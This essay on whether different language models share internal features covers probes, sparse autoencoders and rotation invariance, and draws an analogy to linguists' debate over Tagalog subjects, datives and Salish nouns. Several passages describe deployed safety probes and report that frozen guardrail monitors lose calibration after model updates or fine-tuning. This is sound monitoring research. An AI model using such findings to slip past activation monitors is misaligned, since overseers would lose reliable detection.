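# Comparing Internal Features Across AI Models Without Assuming Shared Categories

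## What features and probes are, and what it means to call them the same

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the text, and interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what they represent. They often report that a model has a "feature", which is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that the numbers represent. For example, a model might have a feature for French text or for requests it ought to refuse. Researchers also often report that two models have the same feature. The meaning of that claim depends on how they found the feature in each model, so the methods come first.

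### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector (a list of numbers) called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream, and researchers usually take activations from this stream. The length of the vector is called the model's width.

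An activation is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Researchers commonly assume, as a working hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Single neurons, which are single coordinates of a layer's activation, match concepts less well. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explain this by superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons and so has room for more features than neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions but can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

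A linear probe is a simple test for such a direction. Researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, run the model on both, and save the activations x at one layer. Then they fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for the first group and low for the second. For a prompt of many tokens, they can average the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. If the score passes a threshold, the system can step in instead of simply answering. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, while having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost.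 Kramár and colleagues stress that probes are fragile, because those fitted on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Researchers can also use directions to change what a model does. They can take the mean activation over texts with a property, subtract the mean over texts without it, and add some multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes. A vector used this way is called a steering direction. The best-known case is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in one of its models. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) recounts that manipulating this direction produced a chatbot that always mentioned the bridge in its answers. Steering tests whether a model uses the information its activations contain about a property, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is there.

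Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random text with the property scores above a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

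Adding 0.3 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a filter that flags anything above 0.55 now flags one of the two harmless prompts it used to pass. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same problem in publicly released models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds when they replaced each model with an updated version. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. A good AUROC on a new model is therefore evidence that the ranking carried over, but not that the old threshold still works.

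### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The standard form, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, has two steps:

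z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E turns an activation x of n numbers into a list z of m numbers, where m is much larger than n, and the function σ sets most of the entries in z to zero. The decoder D then uses z to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each of the m units is called a latent. A latent's activation on an input is its entry in z, and its direction is its column in D. The set of latents is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active latents. Another way to get sparsity, TopK, is to keep the K largest entries of z and set the rest to zero. Peng and colleagues justify sparsity on the grounds that a whole collection of texts may span a great many concepts, but any one sentence contains few of them.

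In a toy example with two-dimensional activations, three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with x and keeps only the largest score, and the constants b and c are zero. For x = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so z = (0, 0, 5) and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals x exactly. For x = (3, 3), the scores are 3, 3 and 4.2, the reconstruction is (2.52, 3.36), and the squared error is 0.36.

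The first activation can also be described exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). This description needs two active latents, and only the sparsity requirement favours the single latent. The reconstruction doesn't show whether the model itself treats (0.6, 0.8) as one thing or as a frequent combination of two. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature. It may not, and separately trained SAEs do learn some different latents.

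Real dictionaries are far bigger. For the smallest Qwen3 model in their release, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for 80 or 160 active at a time. They then found latents that fire on refusals and used them to steer the models towards refusing. But for a property that researchers can already name, an SAE is often the worse tool. Peng and colleagues review a test on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents failed to beat classifiers built directly on the activations. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody had listed beforehand.

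### Why two models' coordinates do not line up

Vectors from two models often cannot be compared directly because they have different lengths. The models compared in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) include Pythia-70m, with a width of 512, Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304, and Llama 3.1-8B, with 4,096. A probe with 512 weights, built for Pythia-70m, cannot score a Llama 3.1-8B activation of 4,096 numbers.

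Equal widths do not help much, because the coordinates are close to arbitrary. Suppose an activation (3, 4) feeds a unit in the next layer with weights (2, 1). The unit receives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the activation space and the weights are both rotated by a quarter-turn, the activation becomes (−4, 3) and the weights become (−1, 2). The unit still receives (−4) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 10, so the rest of the network is unaffected.

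A rotation is a matrix Q whose transpose undoes it, so that QQᵀ is the identity. If x is a row vector and W holds the next layer's weights, then (xQ)(QᵀW) = xW. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method for shrinking models, proves that this works for an entire transformer. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the residual stream by Q and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ, from the first embedding of the tokens to the final prediction, leaves the output unchanged. The normalisation steps between layers don't prevent this. RMSNorm, the simpler kind, only rescales a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so Ashkboos and colleagues first fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

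In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the rotation to a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation they had already simplified. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02, and random rotations changed it by far less than retraining from a different random start does. They also found that in a typical layer of the trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if all coordinates were alike. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Training therefore does make some coordinates different from others, but this finding gives no reason to match coordinate 17 of one model with coordinate 17 of another.

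SAEs add another difficulty because the order of latents in a dictionary is also arbitrary. Lan and colleagues explain that one has to match the latents and then compare the two sets in a way that ignores rotation. In practice, researchers run both models on the same text and look for latents that fire together, or fit a transfer map, a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's. Models split the same text into different tokens, so their activations don't always line up. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, train their shared interface only on activations at places where the token boundaries of all its source models coincide.

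### The universality claim

Olah and colleagues published the best-known statement of the idea that models share features in 2020, as the last of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. As evidence, they found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine detail and coarse pattern in four different image-network architectures. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether such low-level features were typical. They also raised the objection that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated, since dogs have fur, but would still be importantly different features.

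Later work applied the hypothesis to language models, where calling features "the same" can be a weaker or stronger claim. The weakest claim is that researchers can read the same property from both models. For example, Kim and colleagues fitted a separate refusal probe for each of four models and got AUROCs between 0.933 and 0.980. All four models evidently carry information that distinguishes refusal from non-refusal, but the result does not show whether they carry it in a similar form.

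A stronger claim is that the same unit exists in both models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Universality* on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture but the same width of 768. For each SAE latent in Pythia, they found the latent in Mamba's SAEs whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.681. Picking the best of many candidates inflates the average, but a random dictionary would rarely have averaged more than 0.196. Individual neurons, matched the same way, averaged only 0.291. This is good evidence that many latents have close counterparts, although two units can still fire on the same tokens for different reasons, as in the example of fur and dogs.

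The strongest claim is that the unit plays the same role in both models, with similar causes upstream and similar effects downstream. Wang and colleagues compared how Mamba and transformers perform induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. The circuits had similar structures, but Mamba often stores the information about a token one position late, when it processes the next token, and transformers do not. Whether the circuits count as the same therefore depends on whether we describe them broadly or step by step.

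### What a portable detector would save

Kim and colleagues note that developers ordinarily have to rebuild probes and SAEs for every new model. This matters in practice for safety work, because developers would not have to refit and revalidate a detector each time a model changes if it carried over.

Even within a single model, a probe can become less accurate after the model is altered. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-relevant properties, such as harmful requests and personal information, on two models, froze the probes and then altered the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new text, did so in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Refitting the probes on the altered models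 recovered most of the loss, so the property was usually still readable but its direction had moved. Duan concludes that fine-tuning should trigger re-validation of the probes by default.

Separately trained models differ more to begin with. Kim and colleagues screened candidates by fitting a linear map from each model to a reference model and counting how often the map picked out the right text from 4,096. Each candidate succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5%. The main study kept only models that passed, so its results are about pairs that a linear map was already known to fit.

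Linguists have argued for decades over a similar question. Grammars of unrelated languages all use the terms "subject", "noun" and "adjective". Some linguists hold that languages draw these categories from a common stock. Others hold that each language has its own categories, and that "subject", applied across languages, is a comparative concept, a definition that an analyst makes to apply one criterion to all of them. If the second group is right, two languages can both meet the definition without having a category in common. A set of prompts that a researcher has labelled "harmful" looks rather like such a definition, since it comes from outside the models and applies to all of them alike, and two models can both satisfy it with quite different internals. This is only an analogy, and arguments about human languages are not evidence about neural networks, but linguists have long experience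 in distinguishing languages that fit the same description from languages that share a category.

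## Subjects, datives and adjectives: the argument that languages do not share categories

In English, several grammatical tests usually pick out the same phrase as the subject. In "The woman buys fish", the verb agrees with "the woman" ("the women" would take "buy"). "The woman" also comes before the verb, and a pronoun in its place would be "she" rather than "her". The subject is also the phrase that speakers leave out of the command "Buy fish!", that "herself" refers back to in "The woman hurt herself", and that two clauses share in "The woman went to the store and bought fish". Because these tests usually pick out the same phrase, it hardly matters which one a grammar of English uses to define "subject", but in Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, different tests pick out different phrases.

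### The Tagalog subject

In a basic Tagalog clause, the word *ang* stands before one phrase, and an affix on the verb indicates that phrase's role. Personal names take *si* instead, and pronouns have their own forms. Falk's *Philippine subjects in a monostratal framework* describes one purchase in three ways. In *bumili ang lalake ng isda sa tindahan*, "the man bought fish at the store", *ang* stands before *lalake*, "man". It stands before *isda*, "fish", in *binili ng lalake ang isda sa tindahan*, and before *tindahan*, "store", in *binilhan ng lalake ng isda ang tindahan*. The man is the buyer in all three sentences. Linguists call him the actor, roughly the participant who carries out the action.

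A Tagalog sentence therefore has two candidates for subject, the actor and the *ang*-phrase. When they are different phrases, some tests select one and some the other. Falk's examples, several of which come from earlier work by Paul Schachter and Paul Kroeger, show the split:

| Test | Example | Phrase selected |
|---|---|---|
| "Self" refers back to it | "The woman hurt herself", with *ang* before "herself" | Actor |
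| It is the addressee of a command | "Please read this book", with *ang* before "this book" | Actor |
| A question can ask about it | "Who bought the dress?", which requires the verb form that makes the buyer the *ang*-phrase | *Ang*-phrase |
| Two joined clauses can share it | "Juan was teased by his friends and scolded by his teacher" | *Ang*-phrase |
| It can move up to become an argument of "expect" | "I expected the national anthem to be sung by Linda" | *Ang*-phrase |

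The test of which phrase can be missing from the second verb's clause gives two different results. In the Tagalog for "Maria hesitated to borrow the money", the missing phrase is the actor, the borrower, although *ang* marks the money. In the Tagalog for "Maria insisted on being given the money by Ben", the missing phrase is the one that *ang* would have marked.

Schachter (1976), in *The subject in Philippine languages*, concluded that the usual subject properties are split among the actor, the *ang*-phrase and phrases that are both. Himmelmann (1991) credits him with starting the current controversy and reads him as arguing that Tagalog has no subject. Kroeger (1993), in *Phrase Structure and Grammatical Relations in Tagalog*, disagreed. He argued that "subject" is a syntactic notion, so linguists must identify it by syntactic behaviour rather than by who does what to whom. Many syntactic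 processes in Tagalog select only the *ang*-phrase, so he took it to be the subject.

The number of tests favours Kroeger's case, and discounting the commands is understandable, since people give orders to whoever is supposed to act and the addressee would be the actor under any grammar. But his conclusion depends on first deciding that only syntactic tests count, and other linguists decided differently. Hoekstra (1986), in *On the structural subject position in tagalog*, started from Schachter's facts and also made the *ang*-phrase the subject, in support of Noam Chomsky's claim that all languages divide the sentence in the same way. De Guzman, in *Morphological evidence for primacy of patient as subject in Tagalog*, favoured the patient, the participant that the action affects. Falk keeps both candidates as separate grammatical functions, which fall on the same phrase in languages like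 English. These linguists mostly agree about which Tagalog sentences are acceptable but disagree about what should count as a subject.

### The argument from criteria

Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, holds that disputes of this sort have no solution. Linguists identify a category by criteria such as agreement or word order, but these criteria vary from language to language, and many languages lack some of them. When criteria conflict or are missing, no principle determines which ones matter, so linguists pick those that give the result they already favour. William Croft called this practice opportunistic in a 2001 book, and his encyclopedia entry *Comparative Concepts* still lists "methodological opportunism" among the objections to shared categories.

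*Are categories universal?* (Haspelmath, 2007) uses a simpler example, nouns, to explain a 1997 argument by Matthew Dryer. English nouns change their form for number ("dog", "dogs"), Choctaw nouns change for possessor, and Vietnamese nouns do not change at all. If a noun is a word that changes for number, Vietnamese has no nouns. A linguist can use a different test for Vietnamese, but the two tests alone do not establish that English and Vietnamese share a category.

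Some linguists defend using different tests to identify the same category in different languages. Haspelmath (2023), in *Language structures are unique but comparative grammar is nevertheless useful*, quotes Igor Mel'čuk, who considers the subject universal but identifies it mainly by agreement in many Indo-European languages and by its position at the end of the clause in Malagasy. He also quotes Lisa Cheng and Norbert Corver, who recommend using several tests because together they reveal more of a construction's hidden structure. Haspelmath calls the practice "diagnostic-fishing". Doctors diagnose one disease from different symptoms in different patients, but they can also confirm the diagnosis by finding the virus. Grammatical tests that differ between languages can show that the languages share a category only if the test results have a similar common cause.

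Haspelmath uses the term "categorial particularism" for the view that each language has its own categories. In 1911 the anthropologist Franz Boas wrote that the categories in a handbook of American Indian languages "depend entirely on the inner form of each language". He was reacting to a habit of describing every language on the model of Latin. Well into the nineteenth century, grammars of English listed six cases for a noun like "John", including a dative "to John" and an ablative "from John", although "John" never changes. Such grammars could still help readers produce correct sentences, but the case distinctions they described belonged to Latin.

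Haspelmath calls the opposing view, that languages draw their categories from a common stock, categorial universalism. On this view, a language may lack some of the categories in the stock, but every category it has comes from there. *(Non-)universality of word-classes and words* (Haspelmath 2014) describes a major shift from the particularist view to the universalist one around the middle of the twentieth century. In the 1960s, Chomsky made the stock part of an innate universal grammar, though other universalists make no claim about innateness.

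If children are born with a category of subject, it might be shared across languages even if linguists cannot agree on a test for it. Haspelmath answers that linguists who believe in innate categories have no direct access to them and must justify their analyses by the same criteria as everyone else. This is a fair point about evidence. He also argues, less convincingly, that children could hardly learn subjects if linguists cannot find consistent criteria for them. An innate endowment might direct children to cues that linguists have not identified. The argument from criteria shows that no one has established that subjects in English and Tagalog are the same category, but it doesn't prove that they are different.

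Another particularist argument is that the common stock of categories would have to be too large. Peter Culicover pointed out that "enough" is the only English adverb of degree that follows its adjective ("big enough", but "very big"), so it forms a category of one. If every category has to come from the stock, the stock must contain an entry for every such oddity in every language, and the theory no longer excludes anything. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, replies that a universal grammar would only have to supply broad classes such as "adjective", and that learners could work out the finer divisions. That seems right, so particularists must rely mainly on the argument from criteria.

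### Comparative concepts

Linguists compare languages, often hundreds at a time. In the 2010 paper, Haspelmath explains that they can do this without shared categories because they use two kinds of concept under the same names. A descriptive category belongs to the grammar of one language, and linguists define it by that language's own criteria. A comparative concept is an analyst's definition and is not part of any language's grammar. Haspelmath follows some typologists (linguists who compare languages worldwide) in capitalising descriptive categories, as in "the Russian Dative", and writing comparative concepts in lower case.

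His first example is the dative case. In "Anna gave Ben a book", Ben is the recipient and the book is the theme, the thing that changes hands. Haspelmath defines a dative case as a morphological marker, such as an ending, whose functions include marking the recipient of a verb of physical transfer like "give", "lend" or "sell", provided that the language marks the recipient differently from the theme. The definition doesn't mention the grammar of any particular language, so a linguist can check it against all of them:

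- The Russian Dative marks recipients and matches the definition.
- The Finnish Allative matches as well, although its name is different and its ending, *-lle*, also expresses movement onto a surface.
- The Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, does not match. It marks the person whom someone causes to act, like Ben in "Anna made Ben leave", but it does not mark the recipient of a transfer.

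Reiner notes that the Turkish Dative also marks the person caused to act, but it still fits the definition because it marks recipients. Linguists need such a definition to test general claims, for example that a dative marker is always at least as long as the accusative marker in the same language. If they went by the names in grammar books, they would count Nivkh as having a dative and leave out Finnish.

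"Adjective" works the same way. When comparing languages, an adjective is a word that denotes a descriptive property and can be used to narrow down what a noun refers to, as "red" does in "the red house". The second condition excludes "size" and "beauty", which denote properties but do not normally modify a noun. In Lao, words for properties and words for actions belong to a single class, so a Lao word meaning "big" can be a Verb in a grammar of Lao and an adjective in a comparison of languages. These labels are compatible because the first describes how the word behaves in Lao and the second describes what it means and what speakers can do with it.

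This distinction makes an old dispute about Mandarin much less difficult. Haspelmath (2023), in *Word-class universals and language-particular analysis*, cites the Mandarin sentence *wǒmen de gǒu hěn dà* ("our dog is big", literally "our dog very big"), which has no word for "is". Linguists have argued over whether words like *dà* ("big") are adjectives or verbs, and Haspelmath (2007), in *Pre-established categories don't exist*, called the question pointless. A linguist who separates the two kinds of concept can ask which class these words form within Mandarin and, separately, whether they match the comparative definition.

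### Matching a definition and sharing a category

Haspelmath says that the Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative "match" the comparative concept of a dative but do not "instantiate" it. If they instantiated it, both would be examples of one category and could count as the same category. Matching means only that they are similar in the respect that the concept's definition mentions.

For comparing languages, a future tense is a grammatical marker on or near the verb that has future time as one of its prominent meanings. Spanish *vendrá* and Lezgian *qweda* both mean "will come", and both fit this definition. But the Spanish Future can also express probability but not habit, while the Lezgian Future can express habit but not probability. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the two forms share their other meanings because both are future tenses.

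A single category can also match several comparative concepts. The Relative case in Eskimo languages marks both the agent of a transitive verb (the woman in "the woman saw the dog") and the possessor of a noun. It therefore matches the definition of an ergative case, which marks transitive agents but not the woman in "the woman slept", and would also match a definition of a genitive. Specialists do not think the double use is a coincidence, because clauses and noun phrases in these languages have other structural similarities. A linguist who records only "ergative" therefore misses something about the language. Several categories of one language can also match the same concept. Haspelmath concludes that the relation is many-to-many, and that treating comparative concepts as higher-level categories, with the categories of particular languages under them, would only obscure matters.

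Reiner objects that this distinction depends on an unstated and very strict sense of "instantiate". On her definition, B instantiates A if B has all of A's properties and at least one more. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both mark recipients and have other uses, so both instantiate the dative concept. A comparative concept would then be an ordinary but very abstract category shared across languages, and a single category can instantiate several of them. Lander and Arkadiev (2016) also argue that the two kinds of concept are less distinct than Haspelmath maintains.

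Reiner's definition is coherent, and it makes the claim that comparative concepts are a different kind of thing much less mysterious. But it changes less than it seems to. If the shared category contains only what the definition contains, we still can't infer anything about two languages' other properties from the fact that both have it, so the inference from Spanish to Lezgian still fails. A universalist who thinks that subjects in English and Tagalog are the same usually means more than that both fit a definition.

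Haspelmath claims that comparative concepts cannot be right or wrong, only more or less useful. He illustrates this with a dispute about whether nouns can have tense. Rachel Nordlinger and Louisa Sadler counted as a tense marker any marker that affects when its host word applies, and found such markers on nouns in many languages, including Guaraní. Judith Tonhauser used a much narrower definition, which excludes, among other things, markers that express a change of state, and found no tense on Guaraní nouns. Haspelmath argues that the two sides were using different definitions, although they wrote as if they disagreed about a fact. In his view, each definition was useful for its purpose, because the broader one brought together many neglected phenomena and the narrower one might support a strict generalisation.

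Linguists can choose their definitions, but not the results of applying them. Under Tonhauser's definition, Guaraní either has markers that satisfy it or it does not. Joseph Greenberg, who founded the modern comparison of word order, proposed that in languages where the verb normally comes last and possessors follow their nouns, adjectives follow their nouns too. Dryer could later question this because he was using "adjective" in the same comparative sense. Peter Matthews raised a more basic objection in 1997, that laws based on arbitrary criteria would be empty. Haspelmath replies that interesting generalisations cannot be completely empty. That is true but sets a low standard, and linguists still disagree about whether concepts defined this way can support predictions about a new language.

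### Newmeyer's defence of shared categories

Frederick Newmeyer, a linguist in Chomsky's generative tradition, defended shared categories in 2007 against Haspelmath, Croft and Dryer. Haspelmath's *Are categories universal?* summarises the position Newmeyer attacked as the view that linguists need only descriptive categories for single languages and universal meanings for comparing them. Newmeyer pointed out that his opponents' own generalisations depended on form. Dryer's 1992 work on word order, for example, distinguished negative auxiliaries from negative particles. Finnish expresses "not" with an auxiliary that changes with the person (*en* for "I", *et* for "you"), while German *nicht* never changes. Both mean "not", so a purely semantic definition would lose the distinction. Comparison therefore seems to require formal categories, such as "auxiliary", that linguists can recognise in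 any language.

Newmeyer also answered the charge of opportunism. In a 1998 book he argued that linguistic theory provides a way to identify a category across languages, though not always from what is visible on the surface. On this view, the subject is the phrase that underlyingly occupies the highest argument position in the verb phrase. Agreement, word order and reflexives would be symptoms of this underlying structure. The symptoms, and so the tests for a subject, could vary between languages, but they would have a common cause and the definition would stay the same. Newmeyer concluded that formal analysis has to come before comparison, since linguists cannot safely generalise about the elements of a language until they know what those elements are.

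In *Pre-established categories don't exist*, Haspelmath had said that comparison must rest on "substance", because only substance is universal. In his 2010 paper, which began as a reaction to Newmeyer, he concedes that typologists have to refer to form, but argues that they can do so with formal notions that apply to any language, such as order or position. Question-word movement, for example, is a pattern in which a question word appears where its ordinary counterpart would not, as in "What did she buy?" beside "She bought fish". English uses a similar movement in relative clauses, some languages use it only in questions, and others have a general rule that moves any emphasised phrase to the front. All of them fit the definition, though their rules differ. Newmeyer had shown that comparison can't rest on meaning alone, but not that it needs shared categories.

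The appeal to theory is harder to dismiss, but the theory has not produced agreed answers. In Tagalog, Newmeyer's definition would seem to select the actor, since a generative analysis by Guilfoyle, Hung and Travis, reviewed by Falk, puts the agent in the relevant position. Hoekstra, who also built on Chomsky's work, selected the *ang*-phrase. Haspelmath grants that universalism would become more plausible if generative research were converging on a list of categories, but notes that both critics and advocates of the programme, including Newmeyer, had acknowledged that it was not. In 2023 he still saw no concrete proposal for a list of the building blocks of grammar. This long lack of agreement is evidence against the universalist programme, but it does not prove that universal categories don't exist.

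Newmeyer (2010), *On comparative concepts and descriptive categories*, is a reply to Haspelmath's paper and, according to Reiner, discusses at length the semantic roles that Haspelmath's definitions take for granted. These roles can be hard to assign. In "Anna taught Ben French" it is not obvious whether Ben is a recipient, and if linguists settle such cases differently for different languages, the new definitions have the same problem they were meant to solve. Croft's encyclopedia entry describes a way to reduce this problem by defining meanings very narrowly. Some researchers show speakers of every language the same pictures of objects in space, or the same videos of people cutting and breaking things, and record what they say. The stimulus is then identical, as when researchers run two language models on the same text, and only the responses need interpretation.

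### Why languages resemble one another

Particularists still have to explain why so many grammars look alike. Most languages, for instance, distinguish something like nouns from something like verbs. Haspelmath adopts Dryer's answer that such similarities generally have functional explanations and do not require shared categories. People everywhere tend to refer to lasting things, such as dogs and houses, and to describe brief events involving them, such as barking or burning. Each language can develop its own grammatical means for these two tasks, and the results will be similar because the tasks are similar across languages.

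Dryer (2016) takes this further in *Structural congruence*, a message to a mailing list for typologists. Languages that usually put the object after the verb tend to share other word-order habits, but he holds that their grammars have nothing in common and that the similarity exists only in usage, in the order speakers mostly produce. Some of these languages may not even have a category of object. Newmeyer is closer to this view than his defence of categories might suggest. According to Dryer's review of Newmeyer's 2005 book, its central thesis is that typological generalisations are generally due to functional or other external factors, and that generative theory should not try to account for them.

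Functional pressure might also lead learners of different languages to the same categories, not just similar ones. A referee for the 2010 paper claimed that without innate categories, it makes no sense to suppose that children learning different languages end up with the same ones. Haspelmath finds it more natural to assume that they do not, but he allows in a footnote that they might "somehow converge on the same categories", perhaps because the categories are so evidently useful.

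This is the most important possibility for language models, because nobody builds features into them. The particularist argument doesn't exclude it. But two models that fit a researcher's definition of "harmful request" might be like Spanish and Lezgian, whose Futures differ in their other uses. To find out, researchers would have to compare properties outside the definition.

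## Nouns and Wooi pronouns: can comparison predict a new language?

If any category lets linguists predict more about a language than the category's definition states, it should be the noun. Most linguists expect to find nouns in the next language they study. But Beck (1999) cites several works claiming that some languages do not distinguish nouns from verbs. One of the best-known disputes is about the Salish languages of north-western North America.

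### Do Salish languages have nouns?

In 1983 Dale Kinkade argued that Salish vocabulary has no contrast between nouns and verbs. Jelinek and Richard Demers reached the same view, but others, including Thom Hess and Jan van Eijk, disagreed (Jelinek 1993).

The case against a noun-verb contrast in Salish languages is based on where words can appear in a sentence. In English, "coyote" needs "is" to serve as a predicate, the part of a sentence that makes a statement about something. In a Salish language, the word for "coyote" can be the predicate on its own, just as the word for "go" can. Speakers can say something like "go the coyote", meaning "the coyote goes", or "coyote the go", meaning "the one who goes is a coyote". If a verb is a word that can be a predicate and a noun is a word that can follow "the", nearly every Salish word is both.

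Jelinek and Demers (1982) had raised the question for one Salish language, Lummi, in a paper arguing that Lummi has no embedded clauses. The two issues are connected because, if Lummi did have embedded clauses, a linguist could treat "the go" as short for "the one that goes", with an ordinary verb inside a relative clause. "Go" and "coyote" would then no longer look interchangeable.

Hebert (1983), in *Noun and Verb in a Salishan Language*, took the opposite view of Okanagan, another Salish language. A noun can serve as a predicate without becoming a verb, because a predicate is a role in a sentence and a verb is a kind of word. Hebert looked at where words occur and what they occur with, and found at least eleven word classes. Several of these, including nouns, adjectives and prepositions, can serve as predicates.

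Other linguists look at the forms of words. Davis, in *Going Radical in Salish*, dismisses the claim that Salish has no word classes as a "Zombie Hypothesis" that survives mainly in textbooks and typology. In Halkomelem, verbs such as "get bitten" and "crack" have an imperfective form, roughly for an event in progress, but nouns such as "hand" and "box" do not. Davis also cites syntactic evidence from earlier studies.

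A weaker version of the claim is that Salish roots have no word class until a sentence gives them one. Martina Wiltschko has defended this view, partly because Halkomelem speakers can pluralise nouns, adjectives and verbs. Davis points out that if plural marking applied to a root without a class, it should come before imperfective marking, which only verbs take. But the plural imperfective of "crack" is formed by adding a plural marker to the imperfective form, so the root must already be a verb when the plural applies.

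This is strong evidence that Halkomelem has distinct classes of words, but not that one of them is the same category as the English noun. Having a plural form is a standard test for nouns in English, but it does not separate nouns from verbs in Halkomelem. Jelinek also considered it unsettled whether the Salish languages differ from one another, so even a firm result for Halkomelem might not hold for Lummi.

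### Natural kinds and "grue"

Linguists may not learn anything by agreeing to call the Halkomelem class "nouns". Haspelmath (2018), in *How comparative concepts and descriptive linguistic categories are different*, discusses a similar case in Chamorro, a language of the Mariana Islands. One grammar puts words such as "big" in "Class II", which it identifies by the pronouns these words take as subjects. A later study calls them adjectives. If they belonged to a universal category of adjectives, identifying them as adjectives should have revealed further properties, but Haspelmath argues that it did not.

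Haspelmath contrasts such labels with natural kinds, groups that exist whether or not anyone classifies their members, such as gold and the red fox. Someone who learns that an animal is a red fox can predict a great deal about it. But geographers decide what counts as a mountain, and calling a newly discovered landform a mountain adds no information. Haspelmath thinks comparative concepts are like "mountain". The categories of a single language are more like "boyfriend", which exists because the members of a society recognise it, and they do support predictions within that language. If you know that Spanish *nariz* ("nose") is Feminine, you can predict that it takes *una* and not *un*. He uses the term "general category fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that we learn about a language merely by placing one of its categories in a general class.

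Matthew Spike, a linguist at Edinburgh, objects that if cross-linguistic categories are only analysts' constructs, a pattern found in a hundred languages seems to give no reason to expect it in the next one. He called the consequences of this view bad news for the language sciences in a talk, *Do nouns and verbs exist?* (2019), and developed the objection in *Fifty shades of grue* (2020).

"Grue" comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. David Hume had asked in the eighteenth century what reason we have to expect observed patterns to continue. Goodman asked which patterns we should expect to continue, since the same observations always fit many. In the version given in Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011), a thing is grue if it is green and the date is before 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and the date is later. Every emerald observed so far was both green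 and grue, because 2050 has not arrived. Generalising from "green" predicts green emeralds in 2050, while generalising from "grue" predicts blue ones. The evidence and the form of reasoning are identical, so the category must be what makes one prediction good and the other bad.

Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Let "bleen" mean blue before 2050 and green from then on. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue before 2050 and bleen from then on.

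Linguistic categories can have a similar defect. Suppose a linguist defines a noun as a word that changes form to mark number in English or the possessor in Choctaw. The definition fits both languages but can't be used to identify nouns in a third.

If only natural kinds supported predictions, and languages had none, linguists could not use their categories to make predictions about a new language. Spike replies that Haspelmath is too pessimistic about linguistics and too optimistic about other sciences, since biology and even chemistry use categories with uncertain boundaries. He regards linguistic categories as clusters of properties that tend to occur together, though their members vary. Such a category is worth keeping if it reliably leads to predictions about individual languages and linguists can fit it into a causal explanation.

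In a mailing-list message titled *homeostatic property clusters*, Haspelmath (2021) compares this with the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of species, which Östen Dahl had already applied to linguistics. The members of a cluster need not all share a property that nothing else has. Their similarities only have to be stable enough to support better-than-chance predictions, and some causal mechanism has to maintain them. In a species, inheritance and environmental pressures do this.

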